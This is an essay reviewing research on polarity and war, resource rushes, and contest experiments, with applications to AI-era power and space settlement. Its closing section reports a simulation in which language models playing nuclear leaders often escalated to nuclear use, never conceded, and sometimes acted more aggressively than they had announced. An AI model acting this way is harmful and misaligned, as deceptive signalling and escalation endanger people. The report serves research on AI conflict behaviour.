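Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that many powers are safer than two. An arms race starts easily when a state has a single rival, because it watches everything that rival does. With four equal rivals, it can give each only about a quarter of its attention. Alliances also cut across each other when there are many powers, so an enemy in one dispute may be an ally in the next. Deutsch and Singer still concluded, in a passage quoted in To Prove Nothing's blog post *Deutsch and Singer* (2008), that even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, although tight bipolar ones are less stable.

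Kenneth Waltz agreed that many rivals divide a government's attention, but thought this leads to miscalculation and so to war. He also pointed out that the two Cold War superpowers could restrain their allies because they did not depend on them. The United States, for example, made Britain and France give up the Suez Canal in 1956. In 1914 Germany depended on Austria-Hungary, its only ally among the European powers, so it backed that country's quarrel with Serbia and most of Europe went to war. In 1990 John Mearsheimer used similar reasoning to predict that Europe would return to violent rivalry after the Cold War. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) calls that prediction highly inaccurate, since even the war in Ukraine is far from the general conflict he described.

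Others think one dominant state keeps the peace best. A. F. K. Organski argued that the strongest side can get what it wants without fighting, and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight. William Wohlforth added that nobody competes for first place when one state is far ahead. In Robert Gilpin's account, the winner of a great war sets up an order that suits it, and peace lasts until the distribution of power has shifted too far from the way that order divides benefits.

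Nuno Monteiro accepts that a single great power has no equal to fight, but expects it to keep fighting minor states that reject its international order. Consistent with this, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* that the United States intervened significantly more often after 1990. They add that more disputes involving the leading power need not mean more conflict worldwide.

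A weak state is more likely to accept any given demand, but its stronger rival will demand more, so dominance does not necessarily prevent war (Powell 1996, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*). In Powell's model of two states bargaining over territory, the risk of war depends on how far each side's holdings differ from what it could win by force. Suppose war costs each side 10% of the territory's value. A state that holds 90% of the territory and would win 90% of the time has no reason to fight, and neither does its rival. If the same state holds only 50%, it can expect 80% from a war after costs, so it will threaten one. A very unequal world can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on whether wealth is distributed in the same way as power.

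### What the statistical studies found

In a much-cited 1972 test, David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how unequally the great powers shared capabilities between 1820 and 1965 with the amount of war that followed. They scored inequality from 0, if all the powers were equal, to 1, if one had everything. According to Powell, they found that equality was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth.

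Their score also doesn't show whether there is one leader or two. Among five great powers, it is about 0.61 both when two each hold half of all capabilities and when one holds 69% and the other four share the rest equally.

Later studies did not settle the matter. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, counted the blocs of allied states and measured how tightly knit and how separate from one another they were. He found no support for the usual theories, though twentieth-century wars were closely linked to blocs tightening. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, examined European crises from 1816 to 1965. Neither the distribution of power nor the number or tightness of blocs seemed to affect the risk of war.

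Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when capabilities were moderately concentrated, and less frequent when they were distributed very equally or very unequally. If he is right, each of the older theories describes one end of this range. Evidence from a much earlier period suggests that polarity matters little. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* reports that Ted Hopf compared Europe in 1495–1521 and 1521–59 and found that war was about equally frequent in both periods, although polarity had changed.

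Some of this disagreement comes from treating the number of wars and their size as the same thing. Wayman (*Bipolarity and War*, 1984) looked at them separately for wars involving great powers between 1815 and 1965. He counted a period as bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all great-power capabilities.

| | Multipolar periods | Bipolar periods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 34% | 66% |
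| Share of wars that began then | 27% | 73% |
| Share of those wars that were large | about 75% | about 25% |

By these figures, wars started about 28% less often per year in multipolar periods, a difference that could be due to chance, but large wars started about twice as often. These large wars include the two world wars, and the pattern weakens if the periods are divided differently. Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, gives the pattern some support. Using five measures of polarity for 1816–1992, he found that wars lasted longer on average when there were more great powers.

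Wayman also found that the pattern of alliances is almost unrelated to the distribution of power, so a world can have two dominant states without having two rigid blocs. A shift towards looser alliances preceded less war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suspects that states facing a likely war left their blocs to keep their options open, in which case the threat of war loosened the alliances.

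### Whether war has declined

No world war has happened since 1945, and some historians call the period the "long peace". If war is dying out, the number of great powers may no longer matter much. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that violence of all kinds has declined, and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019), using two centuries of data.

Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes Braumoeller's finding that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Even after that fall, the rate could be almost twice as high as in 1815.

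He also found no significant change in how deadly wars are once they start. War deaths roughly follow a power law: most wars are small, a few are enormous, and there is no typical size. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) gives his estimates for a war that has already killed 1,000 people in battle. Such a war has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of being more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. If states fight 50 wars in a century, he estimates about a 13% chance that one of them kills more than 1% of humanity in battle, which is roughly a one in 360 chance for each war.

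The long peace could still be luck. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests this by simulating histories in which the risk of war never changes. There were five large wars between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. If the true rate had always been one every eight years, about eight would be expected in that period, but five or fewer would still occur 19% of the time. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller says it would take another 70 to 75 years without a very big war to be confident that the rate of such wars had fallen.

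His critics are more hopeful. A review published by the peace research institute PRIO accepts that conflicts have not become steadily rarer, but says Pinker had described a jagged, reversible decline, mostly after 1945. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, agrees that interstate war did not decline during the Cold War, and even lists wars missing from the standard data. But he notes that states had fought almost no wars against each other since 2003, the longest such gap since before Napoleon. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that gap in 2022.

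Whether war has declined also depends on the measure. A person's risk of dying in battle has fallen since 1945, partly because the population has grown. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no evidence of a decline in raw war sizes from 1816 to 2007. The important question for S, the chance of avoiding a conflict that leaves almost nothing, is how small wars become huge ones. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that researchers have barely studied this, because they have concentrated on how wars begin.

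### What states spend when they are mostly at peace

Military budgets are easier to measure than the risk of a great war. The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was 2.5% of world output, up from 2.2% in 2016. It was the highest share since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026).

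National shares vary much more. China spent 1.7% of its output on its military, the United States 3.1%, Russia 7.5% and Ukraine 40%. Over the past century, the world's share has probably ranged from about 2% to 6% outside the world wars, peaking in the early 1960s. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent around 40%, about as much as Ukraine does now.

The highest peacetime shares came in the bipolar Cold War, which fits Deutsch and Singer's warning about arms races between two rivals. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) shows that spending also fell after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the number of great powers can't explain every change since. European spending doubled in real terms between 2016 and 2025, and much of that increase followed Russia's attack on Ukraine, which suggests that a specific threat can change budgets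 much faster than the distribution of power changes.

These shares are a rough measure of D, the fraction of resources wasted. They overstate the cost of rivalry by including armed force that even a world government would need, but understate it by leaving out destruction in war and the trade that hostile states give up. We can roughly correct for the destruction using Coe and Dalton's estimate that arming cost at least three times as much as war from 1960 to 2008. If that ratio held in 2025, arms and war together would take at most about 3.3% of output.

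Arsenals can be large and dangerous even when military spending is a low share of output. China's military spending grew by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, while its share of the economy stayed at 1.7%. If output grows a thousandfold, states that still spend 2.5% of it on their militaries can buy a thousand times as many weapons. A war could then destroy far more, even though D would be the same.

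### Few cases, and unlike AI

The modern record contains one clear bipolar period, the Cold War, and one unipolar period, which began when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Nuclear weapons appeared just as the bipolar period began, so nobody can tell whether the superpowers avoided war because there were two of them or because each could destroy the other. The Stimson Center's review points out that a multipolar world with nuclear weapons might be more stable than earlier ones. Waltz thought that these weapons restored much of the simplicity he valued in bipolarity. The Cold War was peaceful only between the superpowers, and millions died in wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere.

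Scholars disagree about which periods were unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Three analyses classify the year 1919 in three different ways. Waltz counts only the years after 1945 as bipolar, but by Wayman's measure two-thirds of the period from 1815 to 1965 was bipolar. According to Wayman, the 1950s had the tightest alliance blocs since Napoleon. But one of Bueno de Mesquita's measures, which gives a bloc of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO, ranks the 1950s among the most multipolar decades.

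Wars between great powers are rare, which makes them hard to study statistically. They began in only six of the 140 years for which Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman had complete data, so reclassifying a single war could change the result. Great wars also change the number of great powers, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

Even a clear result for states might not apply to holders of advanced AI. Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on governments being unable to watch everyone closely, but an AI system might monitor a hundred rivals at once. That would also weaken Waltz's argument about miscalculation. The international systems in these studies had between four and eight great powers, so they provide no data on a hundred. Most of the studies measure power over years, while software that copies itself might change the balance within days. If AI systems could prove that they will keep a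 promise, which states have never been able to do, they might avoid the wars that bargaining theory attributes to broken commitments.

### Settlements too far apart to govern

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* that expansion into space could make humanity less safe, partly because states with no common government would carry their rivalry to new worlds. The philosopher Phil Torres extended this argument to other star systems in 2018, and summarised it for Nautilus. Torres argued that settlers would adapt to different environments, modify their bodies and minds, and develop separate cultures, so over time they would understand and trust each other less. Arms races could then lead to war even if everybody wanted peace.

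On Earth, a state can keep its citizens from fighting because its police arrive in time. Torres argues that distance would make this impossible in space. A patrol ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach the planet Gliese 581 d, which is about 20 light years away, and its first report would take another 20 years to come back. Torres thinks deterrence would fail as well. With billions of species and unfamiliar weapons, a victim might not know whom to punish, and a group that feared a future attack might strike first.

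Milan Ćirković, who co-wrote the aestivation paper, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, which minds that design their own successors could leave behind. He also thinks that raiding another star system would rarely be worthwhile. Like Sandberg, he points out that defenders could destroy whatever the raiders wanted, and he adds that billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. A movement seeking converts could send messages far more easily than it could send fleets.

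Ćirković also doubts that the most extreme weapons are possible. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and the energy in more than 3,000 suns. He also objects that Torres's argument would justify suppressing diversity on Earth. If diversity leads to war, it should be most dangerous here, where enemies can reach each other easily. In his view, attempts to impose uniformity caused history's worst atrocities.

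Distance affects both arguments. Inside the solar system, messages take minutes or hours, so both a common government and war are feasible. Between galaxies, both are extremely difficult. The hardest case may be neighbouring stars, where radio messages take a few years to arrive. Ćirković compares them to the provinces of ancient empires, which rulers governed despite similar delays, but those empires also fought civil wars.

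His reply is strongest against wars for plunder and weaker against preventive attacks. A group that attacks out of fear doesn't need to gain territory, and in the bargaining models such attacks occur even without aggressive instincts. An attacker would still have to destroy every settlement and fleet that could retaliate. History provides little evidence about any of this, because no state has had a rival that took years to reach.

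### Estimates for S and D

For states, D has usually been a few percent, though it was around 6% during the most expensive part of the Cold War. In the hypothetical comparison at the start, the multipolar future lost a fifth of its resources and was still better than the singleton. If that future lost only 3%, it would stay ahead unless S fell below about 0.58.

We can't tell from the data whether S would fall that far. Wayman's figures suggest that a world with many powers has fewer but larger wars, which would lower S on balance, but they come from a handful of wars, most of them fought before nuclear weapons existed. Even Braumoeller's 13% concerns a war that kills 1% of humanity, from which civilisation would probably recover. Nobody has data on wars that destroy nearly everything, and even a small risk of one adds up if it never ends. At 1% per century, S would fall below 0.58 after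 about 5,500 years.

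## Historical rushes for unclaimed resources

People have often raced to claim things that nobody owned, or that a government treated as unowned, though no state has ever had a rival light years away. Under the rule of *first possession*, whoever takes control of such a thing first becomes its owner. The rule has governed farmland, gold, whales, oil and fish, and a version of it still decides who gets a trade on a stock exchange. Economists have tried to estimate how much of the value at stake these races use up.

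### How a race can use up the whole gain

*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) criticised homesteading, the American policy of giving public land to whoever settled it, for causing a wasteful race. Besides riding faster horses, settlers can compete by arriving years before the land is worth farming.

Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, modelled when such races waste value. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, give a version in which only the timing of the claim matters. Suppose a plot's yearly return grows by 3% a year, the interest rate is 5%, and claiming the plot costs $1,000 in clearing and fencing. A settler without rivals would wait until the plot returned $50 a year, enough to cover the interest on $1,000. With many equal rivals, somebody claims it about 30 years too early, when it returns only $20 a year. All its future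 returns are then worth $1,000, so the winner breaks even and gains nothing.

If everyone had waited, the plot would have been worth $326 after costs, valued at the date of the premature claim. The race destroys this net gain, which is about a third of the value of the plot's returns. When economists say that a race dissipates everything, they mean all of the net gain, though the land still grows crops.

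The loss shrinks if one settler can claim the plot more cheaply than anyone else, because that settler only has to move just before the closest rival would break even. With the same numbers and a cost of $1,000 for the winner, the model gives:

| Closest rival's cost | Share of the possible gain that survives |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% |
| $1,100 | 26% |
| $1,250 | 53% |
| $1,500 | 78% |
| $2,500 | 100% |

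Even a 10% advantage saves a quarter of the gain. But rivals can copy a cheaper method or spend resources to acquire it, which makes the race even again. Space settlers whose probes all travel as fast as physics allows would be close to equal in this respect, though some would start nearer to a given star. The model also understates the waste because it counts only the winner's spending, and in a real rush the losers have bought horses too.

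Lueck and Miceli describe other ways to avoid the loss. If everyone knows who has the lowest costs, the others expect to lose and don't enter the race. Courts can recognise a claim early, while only the discoverer is in a position to make one. A government can also assign the rights before anyone races, for example by auction. Auctions use up resources too, since the government has to survey the land, run the sale and resist lobbying over the rules. Buyers will bid less if the government can't protect them afterwards.

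### Free land in the American West

The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers free land if they lived on it and farmed it for five years. According to *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021), the act transferred about a tenth of US land to 1.6 million people.

At noon on April 22, 1889, a gunshot on the border started the first of several Oklahoma land rushes, and people on horses and wagons hurried to stake their plots. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims from five rushes and one lottery. Settlers moved faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as one would expect if they put more into speed when more was at stake. Bohanon and Coelho (1998), in *The Costs of Free Land*, concluded that participants lost some, and perhaps all, of the benefit of the free land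 in competing for it.

"Some, and perhaps all" is a wide range. The claim records show that settlers competed on speed, but not what horses, travel and lost work cost each of them. Land and census records also suggest that far fewer people rushed than the newspapers reported. After one opening, about four-fifths of the 3.5 million acres on offer remained unclaimed. Settlers didn't need to race for land that no one else wanted, so the waste probably came mostly from races for the best plots.

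HistoryNet reports that before the 1901 land opening, Interior Secretary Ethan Allen Hitchcock wanted to improve on "the old method of wild scramble", and officials held a lottery instead. A lottery removes the reward for speed, but people may still spend money to take part. If ten people register for each available plot and each spends $20 on travel, they spend $200 in total for every plot given away.

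Some costs of homesteading appeared long after the settlers had secure titles. Mattheis and Raz compared land on either side of a straight boundary in southern Kansas. On one side, the government sold land ceded by the Osage tribe, and buyers got titles at once. On the other, settlers could get land free after five years of farming. The plots were the same size. In 1990, house values and rents just inside the homesteading area were about half a standard deviation lower than across the line. The local economies had looked similar in 1900 but diverged after 1910.

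Mattheis and Raz suspect that the farming requirement attracted especially good farmers, whose communities were then slow to move into other work. Satellite data in *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* also show poorer land use today on homesteaded land than on land sold for cash, although both kinds of owner had the same legal rights. These comparisons measure the effect of the terms on which settlers got the land, so they are weak evidence about the cost of the race itself. Some of the gap in Kansas may also reflect businesses choosing the other side of the line. Still, the comparisons suggest that a rule for claiming resources can shape who ends up with them. A rule that rewards only early arrival would favour whoever cares most about arriving early, as Hanson's model of the frontier predicts.

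These calculations leave out the largest losers, the Native nations that had held much of the land the government opened to settlers. Allen and Leonard (2021), in *Late Homesteading*, argue that the government used homesteading in the early twentieth century to strengthen its hold on treaty lands it had taken, when it faced legal claims over them. Dissipation counts only what the claimants spend, so it would have been zero if every settler had received a plot without effort, but the Native owners would have lost just as much.

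A defender of the policy could reply that the rush helped the government. Allen and Leonard (2026) argue in *Why the Rush?* that it established American control of contested areas by filling them with settlers, without military force. If so, some of the settlers' spending replaced spending on soldiers, which lowered the net cost of the rush for the United States but not for anyone with a rival claim to the territory.

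### The race to fish

Fish are harder to claim than land because they move. A fisher normally owns only the fish already on the boat, and somebody else may catch any fish left in the sea.

Regulators in British Columbia limited the total catch of Pacific halibut and closed the season once boats reached the limit. This protected the fish but gave each owner a reason to catch them before the others did. Owners invested in faster fishing, and the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six days in 1990. In 1991 the government gave each licensed boat a fixed share of the total catch. Hurrying no longer brought in more fish, and the season soon lasted about eight months. Alaska made a similar change in 1995, after its halibut season had shrunk to a few openings of about a day each.

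This is some of the clearest evidence that assigning rights can end a race, because the fish, the boats and the limit on the total catch stayed much the same while the rule changed. But the length of the season doesn't show how much money the race had used up. If each boat's share of the catch were proportional to its spending, as in the raffle version of Tullock's contest, a hundred equal boats would together spend 99% of the value of the catch. The true figure was probably lower, because boats and crews differ in skill, and Lueck and Miceli point out that users with low costs keep some profit even under open access.

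Those profits can delay a solution, since the people who earn them have a reason to oppose new rules. The race also hurt halibut buyers, because the catch arrived within a few days and processors had to freeze much of it.

Fixed shares raise the question of who gets them. According to Lueck and Miceli, fisheries have based the first allocation on past catches, so the fishers who caught the most receive the most rights and later entrants have to buy theirs. This may protect people who have already invested in boats and gear, but it also gives fishers who expect the change a reason to catch as much as possible beforehand to build up a record. A promise to divide something according to present holdings could set off a similar rush among power holders.

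### Trading races won by millionths of a second

Races on stock exchanges are the best recorded of any, because computers log every attempt. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and news arrives that makes the share worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first wins. All the firms may have seen the news at the same moment, and the only advantage is being slightly faster.

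Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the race to this rule. In their model, fast firms earn the same whether they post offers or try to trade against other firms' outdated ones. If six equally fast firms react to news that makes one firm's offer outdated, that firm has only a one in six chance of cancelling in time. It covers the expected loss by offering everybody slightly worse prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

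Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race*”, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, which hides the losers. The researchers obtained nine weeks of messages from 2015, including the failures, for the 350 largest British companies. For the top 100 of these, they found:

- Each share had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
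- Races made up about 22% of trading volume.
- The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second, the time light takes to travel about two kilometres.
- The average race was worth about £2.

In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

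Each prize is small, but the races are so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The races cost investors about half a penny for every £100 traded outside them, and ending them would reduce the cost of trading by about 17%.

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and nobody has measured what share of it firms spend on speed. The sums are large, though. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a $300 million private project from 2010 for a cable between Chicago and the New York area. Firms have since bought microwave links, rooftops beside exchanges and specialised chips. If they keep investing until more speed is no longer profitable, they may spend most of the prize, though the six leading firms probably keep some of it as profit. Even if they spend all of it, the loss is only about 0.004%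 of world output, so dissipation could be close to 1 here while D, the share of all resources wasted, is almost zero.

This race goes on even though property is secure, with the law protecting everyone's shares and regulators supervising the exchange. It continues because the exchange's own rule creates a new prize every minute and gives it to the fastest firm. Firms also do not exhaust the prize by getting faster. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the 2015 work, describes the opportunities as roughly constant over time. A decade before the London study appeared, firms measured their speed in thousandths of a second, and by 2021 some measured it in billionths.

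Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then process them together in an auction. A firm that is a millionth of a second faster would almost never benefit, so firms would have to compete on price. As of 2021, regulators had ruled on a few proposals to slow trading down but had reached no broad agreement on what to do.

### Rushes that made their own rules

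People racing for a resource sometimes set the rules themselves. When prospectors found gold in California in 1848, there was no effective government to assign claims. Miners in each camp agreed on how large a claim could be and what a miner had to do to keep it. Lueck and Miceli cite John Umbeck's study of these camps as a strong example of property rights emerging once something becomes valuable. Gary Libecap found that mining law in Nevada likewise became more precise as the value of the deposits rose.

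Whalers also settled on rules for claiming whales, although they were rivals at sea. A whale usually belonged to the crew whose harpoon held it fast. Sperm whales were aggressive, and the first crew to harpoon one kept its claim while it stayed in fresh pursuit, even if the line came loose, so a second crew had little reason to join the chase.

Oil producers did much worse. Oil flows underground from one property to the next, and American courts gave it to whoever pumped it to the surface, so each landowner had a reason to drill quickly, before the neighbours drained the field. According to *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, people paid little attention to rights in crude oil until the successful well at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in 1859. Oil then became valuable, as gold had, but rights to whole reservoirs took nearly a century to develop, according to Lueck and Miceli.

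The outcome was even worse for the American bison, because hunters could own the animals they killed but not a living herd. The herds disappeared fastest when the hide trade was busiest. A race to claim a whole resource wastes the racers' effort but leaves the resource intact. When people can own only what they take out, the race also destroys the resource.

The difference seems to lie mostly in how easily people can mark and guard what they claim. A gold claim doesn't move, so a miner can stay and guard it. Cheap barbed wire let ranchers enclose grassland. Stars look more like gold claims than like bison, since everyone can see where they are and predict where they will be. But an unguarded star system is more like the bison if early settlers strip it of whatever they can extract quickly and then move on, as in Hanson's model.

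Some spending in a race also produces something useful. In *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, Leonard and Libecap studied water in the western United States, where whoever first put a stream to use gained a lasting right to the amount of water they used. Nobody knew in advance where the best places to divert a stream were, and the rule rewarded people for finding them. Leonard and Libecap judge the rule efficient compared with the feasible alternatives. This defence would be weaker for distant galaxies, because astronomers can survey them before anyone sets off.

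### How far the comparison with space holds

All these races took place where a state had authority or soon would. Oklahoma settlers registered their plots at federal land offices. The gold camps made their own rules, which Congress recognised in 1866. Halibut quotas work because officials can check what each boat brings ashore. The evidence that rights end a race therefore comes from places where somebody could eventually enforce those rights.

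People in past rushes could also talk to each other quickly. Miners who disagreed about a boundary could call a meeting the same evening. Two groups at neighbouring stars would wait years for each reply, and each would have to decide in the meantime whether to keep arming.

The people in these rushes also mostly wanted similar things. Miners, fishers and traders would all rather keep their money than spend it on a race, so each can gain from a rule that limits the spending. None of these cases shows what happens when some racers, like Carlsmith's locusts, welcome the race itself.

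These differences give the parties more reason to reach an agreement before departure, while they are still close enough to divide the territory, watch each other's launches and punish cheating.

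## Contest and conflict experiments with people and AI agents

Historical records rarely show what the losers of a race spent. In a laboratory, researchers can record every bid and change one rule at a time, such as whether rivals may talk or make enforceable deals. They can also run similar games with AI systems instead of people.

### Bidding for a prize

In a standard laboratory contest, students sit at separate computers. Each receives some money and decides how much of it to bid for a prize, with bids working like the tickets in Tullock's raffle. The computer draws a winner, often matches the students with new rivals, and starts another round. A session may have 30 rounds.

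Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1989, with pairs of students and a prize of $8. In equilibrium, each student would have bid $2, a quarter of the prize. The students bid significantly more on average, and their bids varied widely although they all faced the same choice.

Almost every later experiment has also found overbidding. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies and found significant overbidding in 28. In the median study, bids were 72% above equilibrium. In a two-player contest, bids that high use up 86% of the prize, compared with 50% at equilibrium. In some studies the average player lost money.

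Larger groups overbid by more. Sheremeta reports an experiment by Lim and colleagues that varied the number of players, and its results imply these totals:

| Players | Total bids in equilibrium | Overbidding | Actual total bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the prize | 30% | 65% of the prize |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

The groups of four and nine spent more than the prize was worth, so the earlier limit on waste in a single contest of half of all resources does not hold for them. If nine players who bid like this had combined wealth of three times the prize, they would waste almost three-quarters of their wealth and the prize combined.

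People don't overbid in every kind of competition. In experiments on tournaments, where the best performance wins but luck affects each performance, average effort is close to the theoretical prediction.

### Why people overbid

Some overbidding comes from confusion. A student who doesn't understand the game might pick any number between zero and the endowment, so a larger endowment would produce larger bids. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Students with an endowment of 60 bid 29.3 on average, and students with 40 bid 21.0. These averages are close to the 30 and 20 that random bidding would have produced.

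The two studies that found no overbidding both capped bids well below the value of the prize. But the exact effect of the endowment is disputed. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments: A Comment on the Endowment Effect*, Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed Sheremeta's data and pointed to another experiment in which overbidding first rose with the endowment and then fell.

Many people also seem to enjoy winning. At the end of one experiment, Sheremeta asked students to bid for a prize worth nothing. More than 40% still spent money on a bid, and they tended to be the ones who had bid more for the real prize. Some may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to. Others care about beating their rivals. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of their students wanted to earn more than the rest of the group and would give up some of their own money to do so.

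Players learn little from experience, because overbidding loses them little money. With four players, someone who bids twice the equilibrium amount while the other three bid the equilibrium amount still gets 40% of the expected gain from an equilibrium bid, and a lucky win can hide the mistake. Bids are closer to equilibrium when players split the prize in proportion to their bids instead of drawing one winner, although the equilibrium bids in Tullock's model are the same either way.

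States and companies can hire analysts, so they should make fewer simple mistakes than students do. But they could still want to win or gain status, however much analysis they did. An AI system might have neither problem, or it might have learned the desire to win from human writing.

### Talk, payments and coin tosses

Communication can almost eliminate the waste. Cason and colleagues found that when two contestants can talk, they usually agree to bid close to zero. People also bid less when they have to earn their endowment first or can see photographs of their rivals.

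In experiments, students often agree to a fair coin toss instead of a contest, even when one side is stronger or when the loser could ignore the result. Powell objected to lotteries because the loser could ignore the result. The students had only a few dollars at stake, though.

*Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) tested whether people would pay a rival to stay out of a contest. The 104 students were split into several groups, and each group played 30 rounds in which pairs competed for a prize of 60. In some sessions, one student could first offer the other a payment. If the agreement was enforced, a student who accepted had to leave the prize to the proposer; otherwise, they could keep the payment and still compete.

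| Rule | Share of prize wasted, in theory | Share wasted in the experiment | Pairs that avoided the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offers possible | 50% | 98% | 0% |
| Offers without enforcement | 50% | 69% | 14% |
| Enforced offers | 0% | 29% | 68% |

Enforcement saved most of the prize, as the bargaining models predict. Students also made offers in more than two-thirds of the rounds without enforcement, although in theory nobody should, since the other side will take the money and fight. Most of the savings came from pairs who still fought but bid less, perhaps because even a small offer signals goodwill.

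Even with enforcement, about a third of the offers failed. The average rejected offer was 23.3, although a responder could expect only 15 from fighting in equilibrium. Responders who rejected offers gained about 3.5 on average from the contest. Some may have wanted to win, and others may have resented a rival chosen by chance to make the offer. Rivals with enforceable promises can therefore still waste a lot of resources if one would rather fight than accept an unequal share.

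The prize was worth only $2, and students earned $22 on average, including $20 for turning up. Such small stakes may not be enough to overcome a taste for winning, so these figures are better evidence about the effect of changing the rules than about how much a power holder would waste.

### Sharing a resource

Users of a shared resource can also destroy it, as the bison hunters did. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in the laboratory for *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). People in groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it.

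Groups that couldn't talk overused the resource and lost most of the possible gain. Talking helped a great deal, even though nothing enforced the promises players made, and it helped more when groups could talk repeatedly. Fines without talking reduced overuse, but players spent so much on fining each other that little of the benefit remained. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best.

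Theory predicts that purely selfish players in a game with a known last round would ignore unenforceable promises and never pay to fine anyone. These groups did better than predicted, whereas people in contests usually do worse. The players were again students with small sums at stake, but the ranking of the results is useful for rivals with no authority above them. Punishment without an agreement can also waste resources.

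### Three language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have recently begun putting AI systems into simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games had 329 turns in total.

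On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

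| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

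The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes. Eight of the available actions involved some concession, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four matches against other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. This fits the usual view that restraint breaks down when aggression can't be punished in a later round. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused part of the change.

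Credible signals seem to have helped keep the peace only when they promised restraint. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when stakes were low, but when they were higher it usually went further than it had announced. Two copies of Claude, both rated highly credible, escalated quickly, and one defeated the other by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible but spent 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

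These results look bad for S, the chance of avoiding a conflict that leaves almost nothing, but they depend heavily on how the games were set up. Payne told the models that they were national leaders, gave some of the leaders a taste for risk, and in some scenarios warned them that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, even when time ran out, so the two sides could not both succeed by settling. This made the games more like a contest for a whole prize than like Fearon's bargaining problem. A model could also have inferred that nobody would actually die.

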